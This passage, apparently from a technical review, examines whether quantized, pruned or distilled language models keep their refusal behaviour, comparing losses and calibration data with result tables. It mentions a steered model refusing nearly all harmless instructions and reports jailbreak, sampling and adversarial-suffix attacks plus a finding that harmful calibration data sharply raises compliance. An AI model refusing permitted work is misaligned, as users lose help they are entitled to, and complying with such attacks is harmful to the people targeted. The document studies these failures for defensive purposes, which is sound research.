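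The derivation assumes that the errors are small. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with their originals. The pattern expected for small errors held up to about 0.25 nats per token. Most of the 4-bit models made by plain rounding were within that range, but the 2-bit ones were far outside it.

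### Restoring the output side

Tseng and colleagues' method, YAQA (Yet Another Quantization Algorithm), estimates G as well as H. GPTQ compensates for an error only within the same row of weights, which feeds a single output. YAQA also adjusts weights in other rows, so an error in one output can offset an error in another. It estimates both matrices from gradients for tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. GuidedQuant uses the tokens that actually came next in the text, so its gradients are those of the prediction loss, not the KL divergence.

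The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are typical. The original model's average accuracy is 69.8%. The GPTQ column shows results for LDLQ, an equivalent algorithm.

| Bits | KL per token, GPTQ | KL per token, YAQA | Accuracy, GPTQ | Accuracy, YAQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.241 | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.044 | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 69.4% | 69.8% |

YAQA cuts the divergence by about 30% without using more bits. The reduction is smaller, between 10 and 20%, when both methods also fine-tune the parts of the model they have not yet rounded, because this fine-tuning uses some of the same information about other layers.

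Tseng and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the second-order end-to-end error. The bound tightens as the two small matrices together approximate the full matrix more closely. In their measurements, YAQA's approximation was much closer to the full matrix than GPTQ's.

The amount of computation was an obstacle for large layers, but Birnick and Saab have found a way to get the same result that reduces the arithmetic roughly 2,000-fold for a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. The rounding step takes about four times as long as GPTQ's. There is therefore little practical reason left to treat all outputs alike.

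It is less clear how much this helps preserve refusals. Pinsker's limit is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so cutting the divergence by 30% lowers the limit by only 16%. Tseng and colleagues measured KL divergence, perplexity and task accuracy, but not refusals. G is also computed from the calibration text, so it has the same weakness as GuidedQuant's gradients when that text contains no requests the model would refuse.

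### Training the compressed model to match

One can train the compressed model to reduce the KL divergence instead of approximating it. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (January 2026), Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues at NVIDIA rounded models to NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, then trained them to match the original models' next-token probabilities. They compared this with training on the ordinary task loss, which trains the model to predict the tokens in a set of example answers.

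Their clearest results are for AceReason Nemotron 1.1 7B, a model trained for mathematics and programming. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 73.0 | 63.5 | 54.3 |
| NVFP4, no training | 69.4 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| NVFP4, task loss | 62.1 | 46.1 | 45.9 |
| NVFP4, KL divergence | 71.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
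| NVFP4, KL divergence, code only | 71.0 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| NVFP4, KL divergence, random tokens | 68.6 | 60.0 | 51.7 |

Training on the task loss left the model much worse than rounding alone. AceReason had first learned by imitating worked solutions, then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded its own correct answers. The example answers came from the imitation stage, so training on them again undid some of what reinforcement learning had added. Training on KL divergence used the same examples but took its targets from the finished model, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy.

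This is the best evidence that an output-matching loss can preserve something fine-tuning added. Here the task loss caused the regression and the reconstruction loss prevented it, which is the opposite of the usual worry.

A model can predict the example answers as well as the original does and still have a different output distribution. On held-out data for the larger Llama Nemotron Super, the original and the version trained on the task loss both had a cross-entropy of 0.408 on the example answers, but the KL divergence between them was 0.311 nats per token. The version trained on KL divergence predicted the answers slightly less well, with a cross-entropy of 0.416, but its divergence from the original was only 0.004.

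Even 0.004 is too high for a useful guarantee about a 200-token refusal, as the earlier table shows. The actual change in refusals could still be tiny, but someone would have to measure it. Xin and colleagues reported tests of mathematics, science, programming, instruction-following, long-context reasoning and image understanding, but not of refusals.

Some of the recovery may also depend little on the use of KL divergence. The AceReason run used about 0.8 billion tokens, roughly 3,000 times as many as GPTQ's usual calibration set contains. When Xin and colleagues replaced KL divergence with the squared difference between the models' raw output scores, AceReason still reached 71.7 on AIME 2024 and 60.1 on AIME 2025. Training for a long time to match the original's outputs seems to matter more than exactly how the difference is measured.

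### Can unrelated text restore a behaviour?

The code-only row in the table is relevant to the worry about missing calibration text, because training on programming alone recovered as much on AIME 2025 as training on programming and mathematics together. Xin and colleagues suggest that the original model's full output probabilities carry information about skills that the text doesn't directly exercise. In *QATFactory*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) later found the same strong transfer from code to mathematics. Their distilled 4-bit versions of Qwen 3.5 9B averaged 68.9% in one format and 66.0% in another, compared with 65.4% and 56.4% for the best methods without training.

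If matching on code can restore mathematics, then matching on ordinary conversations might restore refusals, even if none of the conversations contains a harmful request. The rounding errors that damage one skill often damage others too, so correcting them for one skill could help the others. But mathematics and programming both require long chains of exact reasoning, and AceReason had trained on both. Refusals have much less in common with either. Matching on random tokens recovered 1.3 points on AIME 2025 but lost small amounts on the other two tests, which also suggests that the effect is limited.

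A few studies have combined distillation with measurements of safety, although none tests this idea directly. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trains a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the user's input, to make models compressed to 4 bits reproduce the behaviour of a safer system. With a 1-billion-weight Llama 3 model, training on KL divergence brought safety close to that system's level, but usefulness fell by 20%. A KL loss can therefore transfer safe behaviour to a 4-bit model. However, the aim was to add safety the model had lacked, and the weights did not change.

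*SafeSteer* (2026) shows that distillation can transfer a teacher's behaviour on some prompts without its behaviour on others, although the paper is not about compression. Its teacher was a model steered so strongly towards refusing that it declined nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students learned safety from this teacher without also learning to refuse harmless requests. The method was designed to localise what it distils, so ordinary distillation might transfer more of the teacher's behaviour.

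Distillation can also make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained models on another model's written responses to make them resist jailbreaks, but jailbreak success rose. After the researchers cleaned the data, it fell by 6.7 points in Llama 3 8B and 1.7 in Qwen 3 8B but still rose by 7.0 in Gemma 2 2B. These models learned from a different model's text, whereas quantization-aware distillation trains a model to match its own earlier probabilities. The missing experiment is therefore to repeat NVIDIA's training on ordinary text and count refusals before compression, after rounding and after distillation.

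### Does a lower divergence mean a better model?

People who choose among ready-made compressed models often use KL divergence as a quick substitute for running benchmarks. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (June 2026) tested this practice on 28 quantized versions of Qwen 3.6 35B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model with 24 billion weights. They measured each version's divergence on WikiText and compared it with the version's average score on tests of programming, mathematics, instruction-following and tool use.

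Across all the versions, those with higher divergence tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral (−1 would mean a perfectly reversed order). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00 for Qwen and −0.24 for Devstral, and neither was statistically significant. This result is partly circular, because Nikolić and colleagues set the cut-off for "close" where the correlation stopped being significant. But the correlations were similar, at −0.07 and −0.23, when they instead selected the versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score.

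A weaker correlation is unsurprising within such a narrow range of scores, and each group contained only about 16 to 22 models. Nikolić and colleagues also tried 14 variants of the measurement, including one that scored only the response tokens, but none ranked the closest models reliably. When two quantized versions of Qwen disagreed on a programming problem, the one with the lower divergence on that problem was right only 42 to 49% of the time.

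The explanation builds on *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which introduced "flips", the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. In the paper's tests of six quantization schemes, accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. When a model's answer is wrong, its lead over the runner-up is usually smaller than when it is right, so compression changes wrong answers more easily. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B Chat, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became right, which roughly offset the right answers that became wrong.

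Nikolić and colleagues counted the two kinds of flip separately. If a compressed model gains ℓ correct answers and loses d, then on a test with N questions

score of compressed model = score of original + (ℓ − d) / N.

KL divergence tracked the total number of changed answers, ℓ + d, much better than the difference between ℓ and d. Among the versions closest to the original, its correlation with the total was +0.94 for Qwen and +0.55 for Devstral. It had no reliable relationship with the share of changes that were improvements. Dutta and colleagues had also found that divergence correlated closely with flips, at 0.98 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

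### Preserving a behaviour is a different goal

If the goal is for the compressed model to behave like the original, the total number of changes is the right thing to track, because gains are departures from the original just as losses are. A measure that treats gains and losses alike is less suitable for someone who wants the highest score. Dutta and colleagues make this distinction when they separate distance metrics, such as KL divergence and flips, from capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity.

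A compressed model can score better than the original yet match its output distribution less closely than other compressed versions do. Google's 4-bit version of Gemma 3 12B, which the company trained with rounding in place, averaged 70.8% on Tseng and colleagues' accuracy tests, compared with 70.2% for the original, and its perplexity was also lower. But its KL divergence from the original was 0.089 nats per token, higher than that of YAQA's 4-bit versions.

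A distance metric should work especially well for refusals of plainly harmful requests. If the original model refuses 98 of 100 such requests, at most two answers can change from complying to refusing. If ten answers change after compression, at least eight must be lost refusals. Counting changes is then nearly the same as counting lost refusals, so a divergence measured on those requests could be much more informative about safety than Nikolić and colleagues' measurements were about quality.

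The argument is weaker for requests that a model refuses only some of the time, because similar rates of change in the judged labels can have opposite effects on safety. In one of Kaya's two tests, Qwen 2.5 3B continued harmful replies, and 4-bit rounding changed the label on 18% of the prompts, with about two thirds of those changes towards harm. In the other, Llama 3.2 3B faced jailbreaks, and rounding changed the label on 17% of the prompts, with four fifths of those changes towards not complying.

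Average KL divergence is an imprecise measure even of how many predictions change. Felicio measured how often compression changed a model's most likely next token. This rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 across models, texts and methods. KL divergence grows with the square of a small error, so Felicio took its square root before comparing it with the rate of changed tokens. The ratio between the two still varied fourfold across models and texts. When Felicio compared pairs of compression results from different models and texts, the result with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

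The problem arises because averaging before taking the square root hides how the divergence is spread across tokens. Suppose two models both average 0.01 nats of divergence per token. In the first, every token has a divergence of 0.01, so the average square root is 0.1. In the second, one token in a hundred has a divergence of 1 and the rest have none, so the average square root is only 0.01. By Felicio's reasoning, the second model should change far fewer tokens. It could still be more dangerous if a token it changes is the first word of a refusal.

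## Is it enough to put the behaviour in the calibration data?

The simplest remedy is to keep the loss and change the calibration text. If Wikipedia articles never make a model refuse, one can add harmful requests paired with refusals. In one experiment, pruning with general text made more attacks succeed, and calibrating on refusals instead prevented about three quarters of that increase. Nobody seems to have run the same test with quantization. For other skills, the most careful comparison of calibration texts found that the choice of text made almost no difference at 4 bits.

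### What refusals add to H

GPTQ's loss depends on the calibration text only through H, the average products of a layer's inputs. If a share λ of the tokens comes from harmful requests and refusals, then

H = (1 − λ) H_general + λ H_refusal.

In the earlier two-input example, an error of 0.5 on the refusal weight added only 0.000025 to the loss. Suppose that 8 of 128 calibration sequences now consist of harmful requests and refusals, and that the refusal feature equals 1 on half of their tokens. The feature's mean square rises from 0.0001 to about 0.031, so the same error adds 0.0078 to the loss, roughly 300 times as much, and the method will damage the common feature's weight instead.

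The added text also fills in the off-diagonal entries of H, so GPTQ can adjust the weights on inputs that are active alongside the refusal feature to compensate for an error in that feature's weight.

Wanda, the pruning method that scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input, behaves similarly. Suppose it must remove one of two weights in the same matrix row, a refusal weight of 0.8 or a common weight of 0.05. On general text, the root mean square of the refusal feature is 0.01, so the scores are 0.008 and 0.05, and Wanda removes the refusal weight. On refusal text, the feature's root mean square is about 0.71, which raises the refusal weight's score to 0.57, and Wanda removes the common weight instead.

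### The same pruning rule with different text

The closest controlled comparison is in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Chhabra and Khalili used Wanda to remove half the weights of two chat models, once with refusals as the calibration data and once with general instructions. The refusal set contained the instructions that Llama 2 7B Chat declined, out of 420 harmful ones from AdvBench, together with its replies. The general set was a cleaned version of Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and contained no safety-related prompts.

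The table gives attack success rates as percentages. The plain requests did not include the markers that normally surround a user's message. In the sampling attack, the attacker changes the decoding settings and tries five times. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, found by optimisation, that makes a model more likely to comply. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights and uses no calibration text.

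| Model and calibration text | Plain request | Sampling attack, with markers | Sampling attack, no markers | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unpruned | 16 | 0.6 | 27 | 9 |
| Llama 2 7B, refusals | 17 | 0 | 26 | 13 |
| Llama 2 7B, general | 17 | 2.2 | 31.6 | 24 |
| Llama 2 7B, magnitude pruning | 60 | 1 | 49.6 | 35 |
| Llama 3 8B, unpruned | 1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals | 1 | 7 | 7.6 | 4 |
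| Llama 3 8B, general | 4 | 11.2 | 12 | 13 |

The models calibrated on refusals did better than those calibrated on general text in seven of the eight comparisons and equally well in the other. The difference was clearest with adversarial suffixes, where pruning with general text raised attack success by 15 points in Llama 2 and 12 in Llama 3, while pruning with refusals raised it by 4 and 3.

Changing the calibration text without changing the pruning rule prevented most of the loss, which supports the view that missing calibration text causes part of the damage. The change worked even though Wanda works on one layer at a time, and even though the refusal direction ended up further from the original model's than it did after pruning with general text.

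This evidence is weak, however, because there were only 100 test prompts and two compressed copies of a model will disagree on some of them by chance, as Kaya's 8-bit copies did with their originals. If the two pruned versions of Llama 2 disagreed on 30 prompts, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 5 points, so the observed gap of 11 points would be only about twice that.

Chhabra and Khalili also counted an attack as successful whenever the reply lacked a stock refusal phrase, so incoherent text counted as compliance. This measure may favour a model calibrated on those same phrases. The test prompts also came from AdvBench, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of harmful request.

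Calibrating with refusals protected that behaviour but somewhat reduced general ability. Average accuracy on five standard tasks after pruning was 59.5% with refusals and 61.2% with general instructions for Llama 2, and 61.4% and 61.7% for Llama 3. Most of Llama 2's gap came from science questions and a pronoun resolution test.

### The missing test with quantization

Chhabra and Khalili also quantized both models with AWQ, but calibrated it only on the Pile. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) put harmful prompts in the calibration set for quantization, but they also replaced the reconstruction loss on those prompts with a different loss, so the effect of adding the prompts alone is unknown.

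*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing this, but in reverse, using examples of the opposite behaviour. It supplied quantization methods with either ten ordinary conversations or ten harmful requests with compliant answers. With AQLM, which stores weights as sums of learned vectors, 4-bit Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 18.5% of harmful requests after the ordinary conversations and 77.4% after the harmful ones. The uncompressed model complied with 0.3%.

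At 8 bits, the rate after harmful examples was still 75.3%. Rounding to 8 bits is mild, so the damage must have come mainly from something else. Every method whose results changed with the data also fine-tuned the model on it, and fine-tuning on compliant answers teaches compliance. The paper treats AWQ as needing no data and does not vary its calibration text.

The target of a reconstruction loss is the original model's output on the calibration text, even if that text contains wrong answers. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026) added exam-style questions to the calibration set of SignRound V2, which repeatedly adjusts the rounding to match each block's original output. When they marked wrong answers as correct, the 2-bit models kept about 90% of the accuracy gain from adding the questions.

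If refusals work the same way, harmful requests in the calibration data would help protect them under a reconstruction loss even without refusals attached, because the requests alone activate the features that lead to refusal. Chhabra and Khalili's design could be used to test this by pruning with the same requests paired with compliant answers.

### Retraining with and without refusals

Fine-tuning can also restore refusals when the data contain them. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole blocks of layers from four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, then retrained them briefly. The models refused 66 to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29 to 51% afterwards.

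Dhoka and colleagues removed the blocks that changed their inputs least, measured on 126 examples. These included 21 safety examples from a pool of harmful and harmless requests. Including them was not enough to preserve refusals, although there was no comparison without them. Removing a whole block is also a much coarser change than rounding. Scores for function calling and mathematics fell to at most 7% of their original values, so a quality check would have caught these models.

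For retraining, the unpruned model wrote answers to prompts from six pools, one of them for safety. The pruned model then trained to predict the text of those answers, with the loss counted on response tokens only. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, not a layer-wise error or a KL divergence from the original's probabilities. Three mixtures of the same size had very different effects on Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

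| Version | Share of safety data | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 97% | 51% |
| Retrained, equal shares | one sixth | about 99% | 59% |
| Retrained, shares set by damage | small | about 68% | 9% |
| Retrained, planned mixture | none | 50% | 6% |

The two approximate figures are derived from the paper's balanced safety score, which averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones. The score itself barely reflects the change. It is 0.73 for the original model, 0.70 for the one calibrated with equal shares and 0.72 for the one calibrated with no safety data, even though that last model refuses only half of the unsafe prompts.

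With equal shares, retraining restored both the refusals and the original model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. After retraining on 4.48 million tokens instead of 1 million, the model still refused 52% of harmless prompts. A faithful copy should reproduce this tendency, but a developer might not want it. Retraining on five other kinds of prompt without safety data did not restore the refusals, whereas distillation on code did recover mathematical ability.

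The amount of data for other skills varied too, so the table does not isolate the effect of the safety data. The test had 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts. Dhoka and colleagues detected refusals by matching phrases and did not judge whether the other replies were harmful. The phrase matching agreed with a human label for 92% of 240 replies.

### Does matching the text to the skill help?

Many more studies have varied the calibration text to preserve knowledge and reasoning. A 2023 study by Miles Williams and Nikolaos Aletras compared five sources of text. Jiang and colleagues summarise it as finding that the effect of the text depended on the task and model, and that 4-bit quantization was less sensitive to it than pruning. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) tests even random punctuation as calibration text, and reports that the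 choice of text matters less for newer models.

In *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) found larger effects when they matched the text to a subject. These are their scores for Llama 3 8B after 4-bit GPTQ, in per cent:

| Calibration text | Common sense | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 68.8 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
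| Mathematics questions | 63.2 | 36.9 | 32.2 |
| Programming questions | 62.8 | 29.8 | 39.3 |

Calibrating on each specialised text improved the matching skill and lowered the other two. The same pattern appeared with AWQ and two pruning methods. Perplexity also rose with every specialised text, so someone choosing the calibration text by perplexity would have picked Wikipedia each time.

Language mattered as well. The mathematics score fell from 31.2% to 16.7% when the general calibration text was Japanese instead of English.

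Some of these numbers are hard to trust. Using 128 random passages instead of 16 lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's programming score under GPTQ from 57.7% to 34.0%, a drop more than twice as large as the gain from calibrating on programming questions. The score may depend heavily on which passages are sampled.

Jiang and colleagues tested this more carefully, comparing each pair of calibration texts on four random samples. They compared a mix of 128 general documents and 80 documents of questions from tasks where performance had dropped at 2 bits with a larger set of general text. Across six models and ten tasks, average accuracy at 4 bits changed by between −0.08 and +0.01 points for all four methods, including GPTQ and AWQ.

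Including the questions in the calibration text raised SignRound V2's average accuracy at 2 bits by 1.83 points. In the five models with results for each task, the tasks chosen for protection gained 3.86 points, while those with no related calibration text gained only 0.20. A version of the method without the repeated adjustments gained nothing, which suggests that a quantizer needs enough freedom to use better text.

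The two studies do not contradict each other outright. Jiang and colleagues kept mostly general text in the calibration data and mostly tested multiple-choice questions, while He and colleagues replaced all the text and tested written solutions and code. But the near-zero result at 4 bits is a reason for caution about refusals, because most people would want the remedy to work at that precision.

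### Letting the model write its own text

Another approach is to generate the calibration set with the model to be compressed. In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) gave each model only the token that marks the start of a text and let it continue, hoping the result would resemble the model's undisclosed training data.

With 4-bit AWQ, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.6% on standard tasks after self-calibration, 66.9% after calibration on C4 and 66.0% after calibration on random tokens. The choice of calibration data mattered much more for SparseGPT, a pruning method, where the corresponding scores were 53.8%, 54.8% and 47.3%. Self-calibration would probably not protect refusals, because nothing steers the model towards harmful requests when it generates text without a prompt. It would be more useful to start from harmful requests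 and let the model write the replies, as Dhoka and colleagues did for retraining.

He et al. group candidate calibration texts by the activations they produce in the original model, then take the text nearest the centre of each group. A rare kind of text that forms its own group therefore counts as much as a common one, which could help preserve refusals if the pool contains any. In their tests, the method beat self-generated text by only about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, and none of the tests measured safety.

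### How much of the text should be refusals?

Calibrating only on the target behaviour can work less well than mixing in general text. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this the alignment-diversity tradeoff in *Beyond Activation Alignment*. Their method, Task-Aware Sensitivity Analysis (TASA), chooses both the calibration mix and the number of bits for each layer. When they varied the mix of Wikipedia text and mathematics problems for Llama 3 8B, average accuracy peaked at 68.9% with about half of each and fell to 68.3% with mathematics alone. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best mix was about three quarters Wikipedia.

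H explains why. Mathematics problems activate a narrower range of directions than general text, so errors along the others become cheap. In layers important for reasoning, using mathematics alone cut the effective number of active directions from 6 to 3. Wang and colleagues model the expected loss as

f(α) = tr(H_test H_α⁻¹),

where α is the share of general text, H_α comes from the calibration mix and H_test from the text that the finished model will meet. For uncorrelated features, f adds up each feature's mean square in use divided by its mean square in calibration. A feature that is active in use but nearly absent from calibration makes f very large.

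Suppose general text gives a common feature a mean square of 1 and a refusal feature 0.01, refusal text gives the reverse, and harmful requests make up a tenth of real use. Calibrating on general text alone gives f = 11.8, and calibrating on refusals alone gives f = 90. A mix with 10% refusals, which matches real use, gives 2.0, while a mix with 25% refusals gives 1.6. In this model, the best calibration set contains a larger share of the rare behaviour than real use does. However, the formula exaggerates the penalties for calibrating on only one kind of text, because the grid limits how large a rounding error can be.

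The measured benefit of mixing was only 0.6 points, and Wang and colleagues did not test refusals. It is also unclear how TASA finds the best mix automatically. It selects the mix whose activation sizes across layers most resemble the target task's, but that resemblance is highest for pure task text in the paper's measurements.

Their results on bit allocation may be more relevant to refusals. They rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits and measured the damage to perplexity and to predictions on mathematics problems. In Llama 3 8B, the layers' rankings on these two measures were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.08. If refusals also depend on layers that matter little for perplexity, including harmful requests in the calibration data could help identify which layers need extra bits, even when it has little effect on the rounding itself.

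### Behaviours that nobody listed

Putting a behaviour in the calibration data requires knowing in advance that it needs protection. "Refusing harmful requests" is too broad a description, because a model may handle requests differently depending on their language or form. Al Hakim and colleagues tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic, and found that quantization did especially severe damage outside English. A calibration set of English refusals might not prevent that damage. The set should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so that the objective favours preserving the boundary between them.

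The more behaviours the calibration set covers, the fewer sequences each can have. Sixteen behaviours with eight sequences each would fill a set of 128, leaving no room for general text. A larger set would reduce sampling error but would not remove this trade-off, because H is an average over the calibration text, so raising the weight of one kind of text lowers the weight of the rest.

Even with well-chosen calibration text, GPTQ's layer-wise loss does not account for which output errors would turn a refusal into compliance. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy gains from better calibration text did not consistently correspond to changes in reconstruction error. Including harmful requests in the calibration data may therefore be more useful with an end-to-end loss.

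## Does pushing the compressed model away from its pre-trained version help?

Wee and colleagues push the compressed model away from the pre-trained model, so they don't have to list the behaviours to preserve in advance. At 4 bits, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a multiple-choice safety test to 60.1, compared with 58.0 for ordinary KL divergence and 62.6 for the uncompressed model. Other models gained less than a point, and the test does not measure refusals. The paper's proof that an exact copy of the fine-tuned model minimises the loss is wrong.

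### A pull and a push

The method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), keeps OSTQuant's learned rotations and scalings but changes the loss used to train them. The rotations and scalings affect only the rounding errors.

The loss involves the pre-trained model, the fine-tuned model and the quantized model. At each position in the calibration text, all three give a probability to every token in the vocabulary, which for Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 entries. CAQ then picks two sets of 500 tokens. The pull set contains the tokens that the fine-tuned model considers most likely. The push set contains those whose probability differs most between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models. Within each set, CAQ rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and calculates

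loss = KL(p_FT ‖ p_Q) on the pull set − α · KL(p_PT ‖ p_Q) on the push set.

Here p_FT, p_PT and p_Q are the probabilities from the fine-tuned, pre-trained and quantized models, and α is 0.75. The first term rewards similarity to the fine-tuned model. The second has a minus sign, so it rewards distance from the pre-trained one.

The pull term comes from *OstQuant*, by Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2025). They first tried the ordinary prediction loss, which gave the compressed Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 5.38 on WikiText-2, lower than the uncompressed model's 5.47. But its accuracy on a set of easy science questions was 69.9%, compared with 72.7% when they matched the original model's probabilities, so the prediction loss had probably overfitted the small calibration set. They matched the probabilities of only the most likely tokens because they thought the many very unlikely ones would add noise.

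A small example shows what the push adds. Suppose a reply to a harmful request can begin with only three tokens, and each set holds two:

| First token | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 30% | 70% | 40 |
| "Sorry" | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| "Sure" | 60% | 5% | 55 |

The pull set is "I" and "Sorry", and the push set is "Sure" and "I". If quantization changes the probabilities to 60%, 20% and 20%, the pull term is only 0.0005, because "I" is still about three times as likely as "Sorry". On the push set, the divergence from the pre-trained model is 0.38, so the loss is 0.0005 − 0.75 × 0.38 = −0.29. For an exact copy of the fine-tuned model, the pull term is 0 and the divergence is 1.19, which gives a lower loss of −0.89. The push therefore favours the copy, even though the pull hardly distinguishes the two. (In practice "Sure" would usually be among the 500 most likely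 tokens, so the pull would detect the change as well.)

Wee and colleagues compressed Llama 2 7B in 26 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant. They merge the transformations into the weights, so these don't slow down the finished model.

### What Wikipedia can teach about safety

CAQ calibrates on 128 samples of WikiText-2 and uses no safety prompts. This is convenient, but training never involves a choice like the one between "Sorry" and "Sure". The push set contains whichever tokens fine-tuning made more or less likely to continue an encyclopaedia article.

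Fine-tuning changes those predictions too. It makes Llama 3.1 8B worse at predicting the articles in WikiText-2, raising its perplexity from 6.14 to 7.23. Wee and colleagues describe the tokens with the largest differences as the place where safety training altered the model, but on this text many of the differences probably come from learning to chat and follow instructions.

The push could still protect refusals indirectly. A rotation affects every input, so one that preserves the effects of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text may also preserve them on other text, much as distillation on code restored mathematical ability. Only a safety test can show whether this protection extends to refusals.

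### Four losses in the same pipeline

The best evidence for CAQ is a controlled comparison on Llama 3.1 8B at W4A4. Wee and colleagues kept the type of transformation and the rounding algorithm the same and changed only the loss. They measured safety with SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, and general knowledge with MMLU.

| Version | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 16 bits | 6.14 | 63.9 | 50.3 |
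| Fine-tuned, 16 bits | 7.23 | 68.3 | 62.6 |
| Squared error (MSE) | 8.37 | 62.2 | 57.2 |
| KL divergence | 8.28 | 62.3 | 58.0 |
| KL divergence, likely tokens only | 8.29 | 62.8 | 57.5 |
| Contrastive loss | 8.41 | 62.7 | 60.1 |

The contrastive loss recovered 2.1 of the 4.6 points the model lost with KL divergence. Its perplexity was slightly worse and its MMLU score was about the same, so the improvement does not seem to come from better compression overall. The three reconstruction losses were within a point of one another on SafetyBench, so the choice among them seems to matter little here.

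The gains were smaller on other models. The next table compares CAQ with OSTQuant, which uses the KL loss on likely tokens. The last column is the change in average accuracy on eleven general tasks.

| Model | SafetyBench, uncompressed | OSTQuant | CAQ | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | −0.6 |

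Mistral 7B's score rose from 57.1 to 57.8, and Llama 2 13B scored between 55 and 56 with both methods. With CAQ, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 lost more accuracy on general tasks than they gained on SafetyBench. These losses are small, but they fit poorly with Wee and colleagues' statement that the method does not sacrifice general capabilities.

### How much of the gain comes from tuning?

Wee and colleagues also varied α and compared three ways of choosing tokens for the loss. "All" uses the full vocabulary for both terms. "Likely" uses the fine-tuned model's most probable tokens for the pull and the pre-trained model's most probable tokens for the push. "Changed" is the rule CAQ uses. Each cell gives the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and then its SafetyBench score.

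| Tokens used | α = 0.10 | α = 0.20 | α = 0.50 | α = 0.75 | α = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.35 / 58.4 | 8.42 / 58.5 | 8.86 / 59.1 | 10.68 / 59.7 | 69,031 / 55.7 |
| Likely | 8.34 / 58.6 | 8.45 / 58.5 | 8.95 / 58.7 | 10.79 / 60.5 | 210,176 / 55.2 |
| Changed (CAQ) | 8.28 / 58.6 | 8.31 / 58.7 | 8.40 / 58.1 | 8.41 / 60.1 | 8.43 / 59.0 |

CAQ's safety score changes unevenly as the push gets stronger. It falls slightly between strengths of 0.20 and 0.50, rises by 2 points at 0.75, then falls by 1.1 at 1.00. The size of the push set has a similarly uneven effect. The score is 57.5 with no push, 57.0 with 5 tokens, 58.4 with 10, 57.4 with 50, 59.1 with 100, 60.1 with 500 and 59.7 with 1,000.

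Some of this variation must be noise. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions, so a score near 60 has a standard error of about half a point, before counting any randomness in training. The headline result comes from the best setting in both experiments, and those settings were chosen using the same benchmark on which the result is reported. Averaged over the five values of α, CAQ scores 58.9, which is 0.9 points above full KL divergence and 1.4 above the version limited to likely tokens.

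The ablations suggest that the settings were chosen on Llama 3.1. If so, the other models are a fairer test. Where their exact scores are known, they gained between 0.3 and 0.8 points over OSTQuant. All the gains are positive, so the push may well have a real effect on SafetyBench, but that effect is probably closer to one point than to two and a half.

### The minimum that isn't there

At α = 1, perplexity exploded for both alternative versions of the loss. Wee and colleagues attribute the full-vocabulary version's failure to very unlikely tokens, whose small gradients the loss magnifies. But the version limited to likely tokens did even worse. The formula for the loss suggests a simpler explanation.

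Their appendix analyses the full-vocabulary loss with α = 1,

KL(p_FT ‖ q) − KL(p_PT ‖ q),

where q is the quantized model's distribution. It concludes that the loss is lowest when q equals p_FT. Two tokens are enough to show that this is false. Let the fine-tuned model give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the pre-trained model 0.1 and 0.9:

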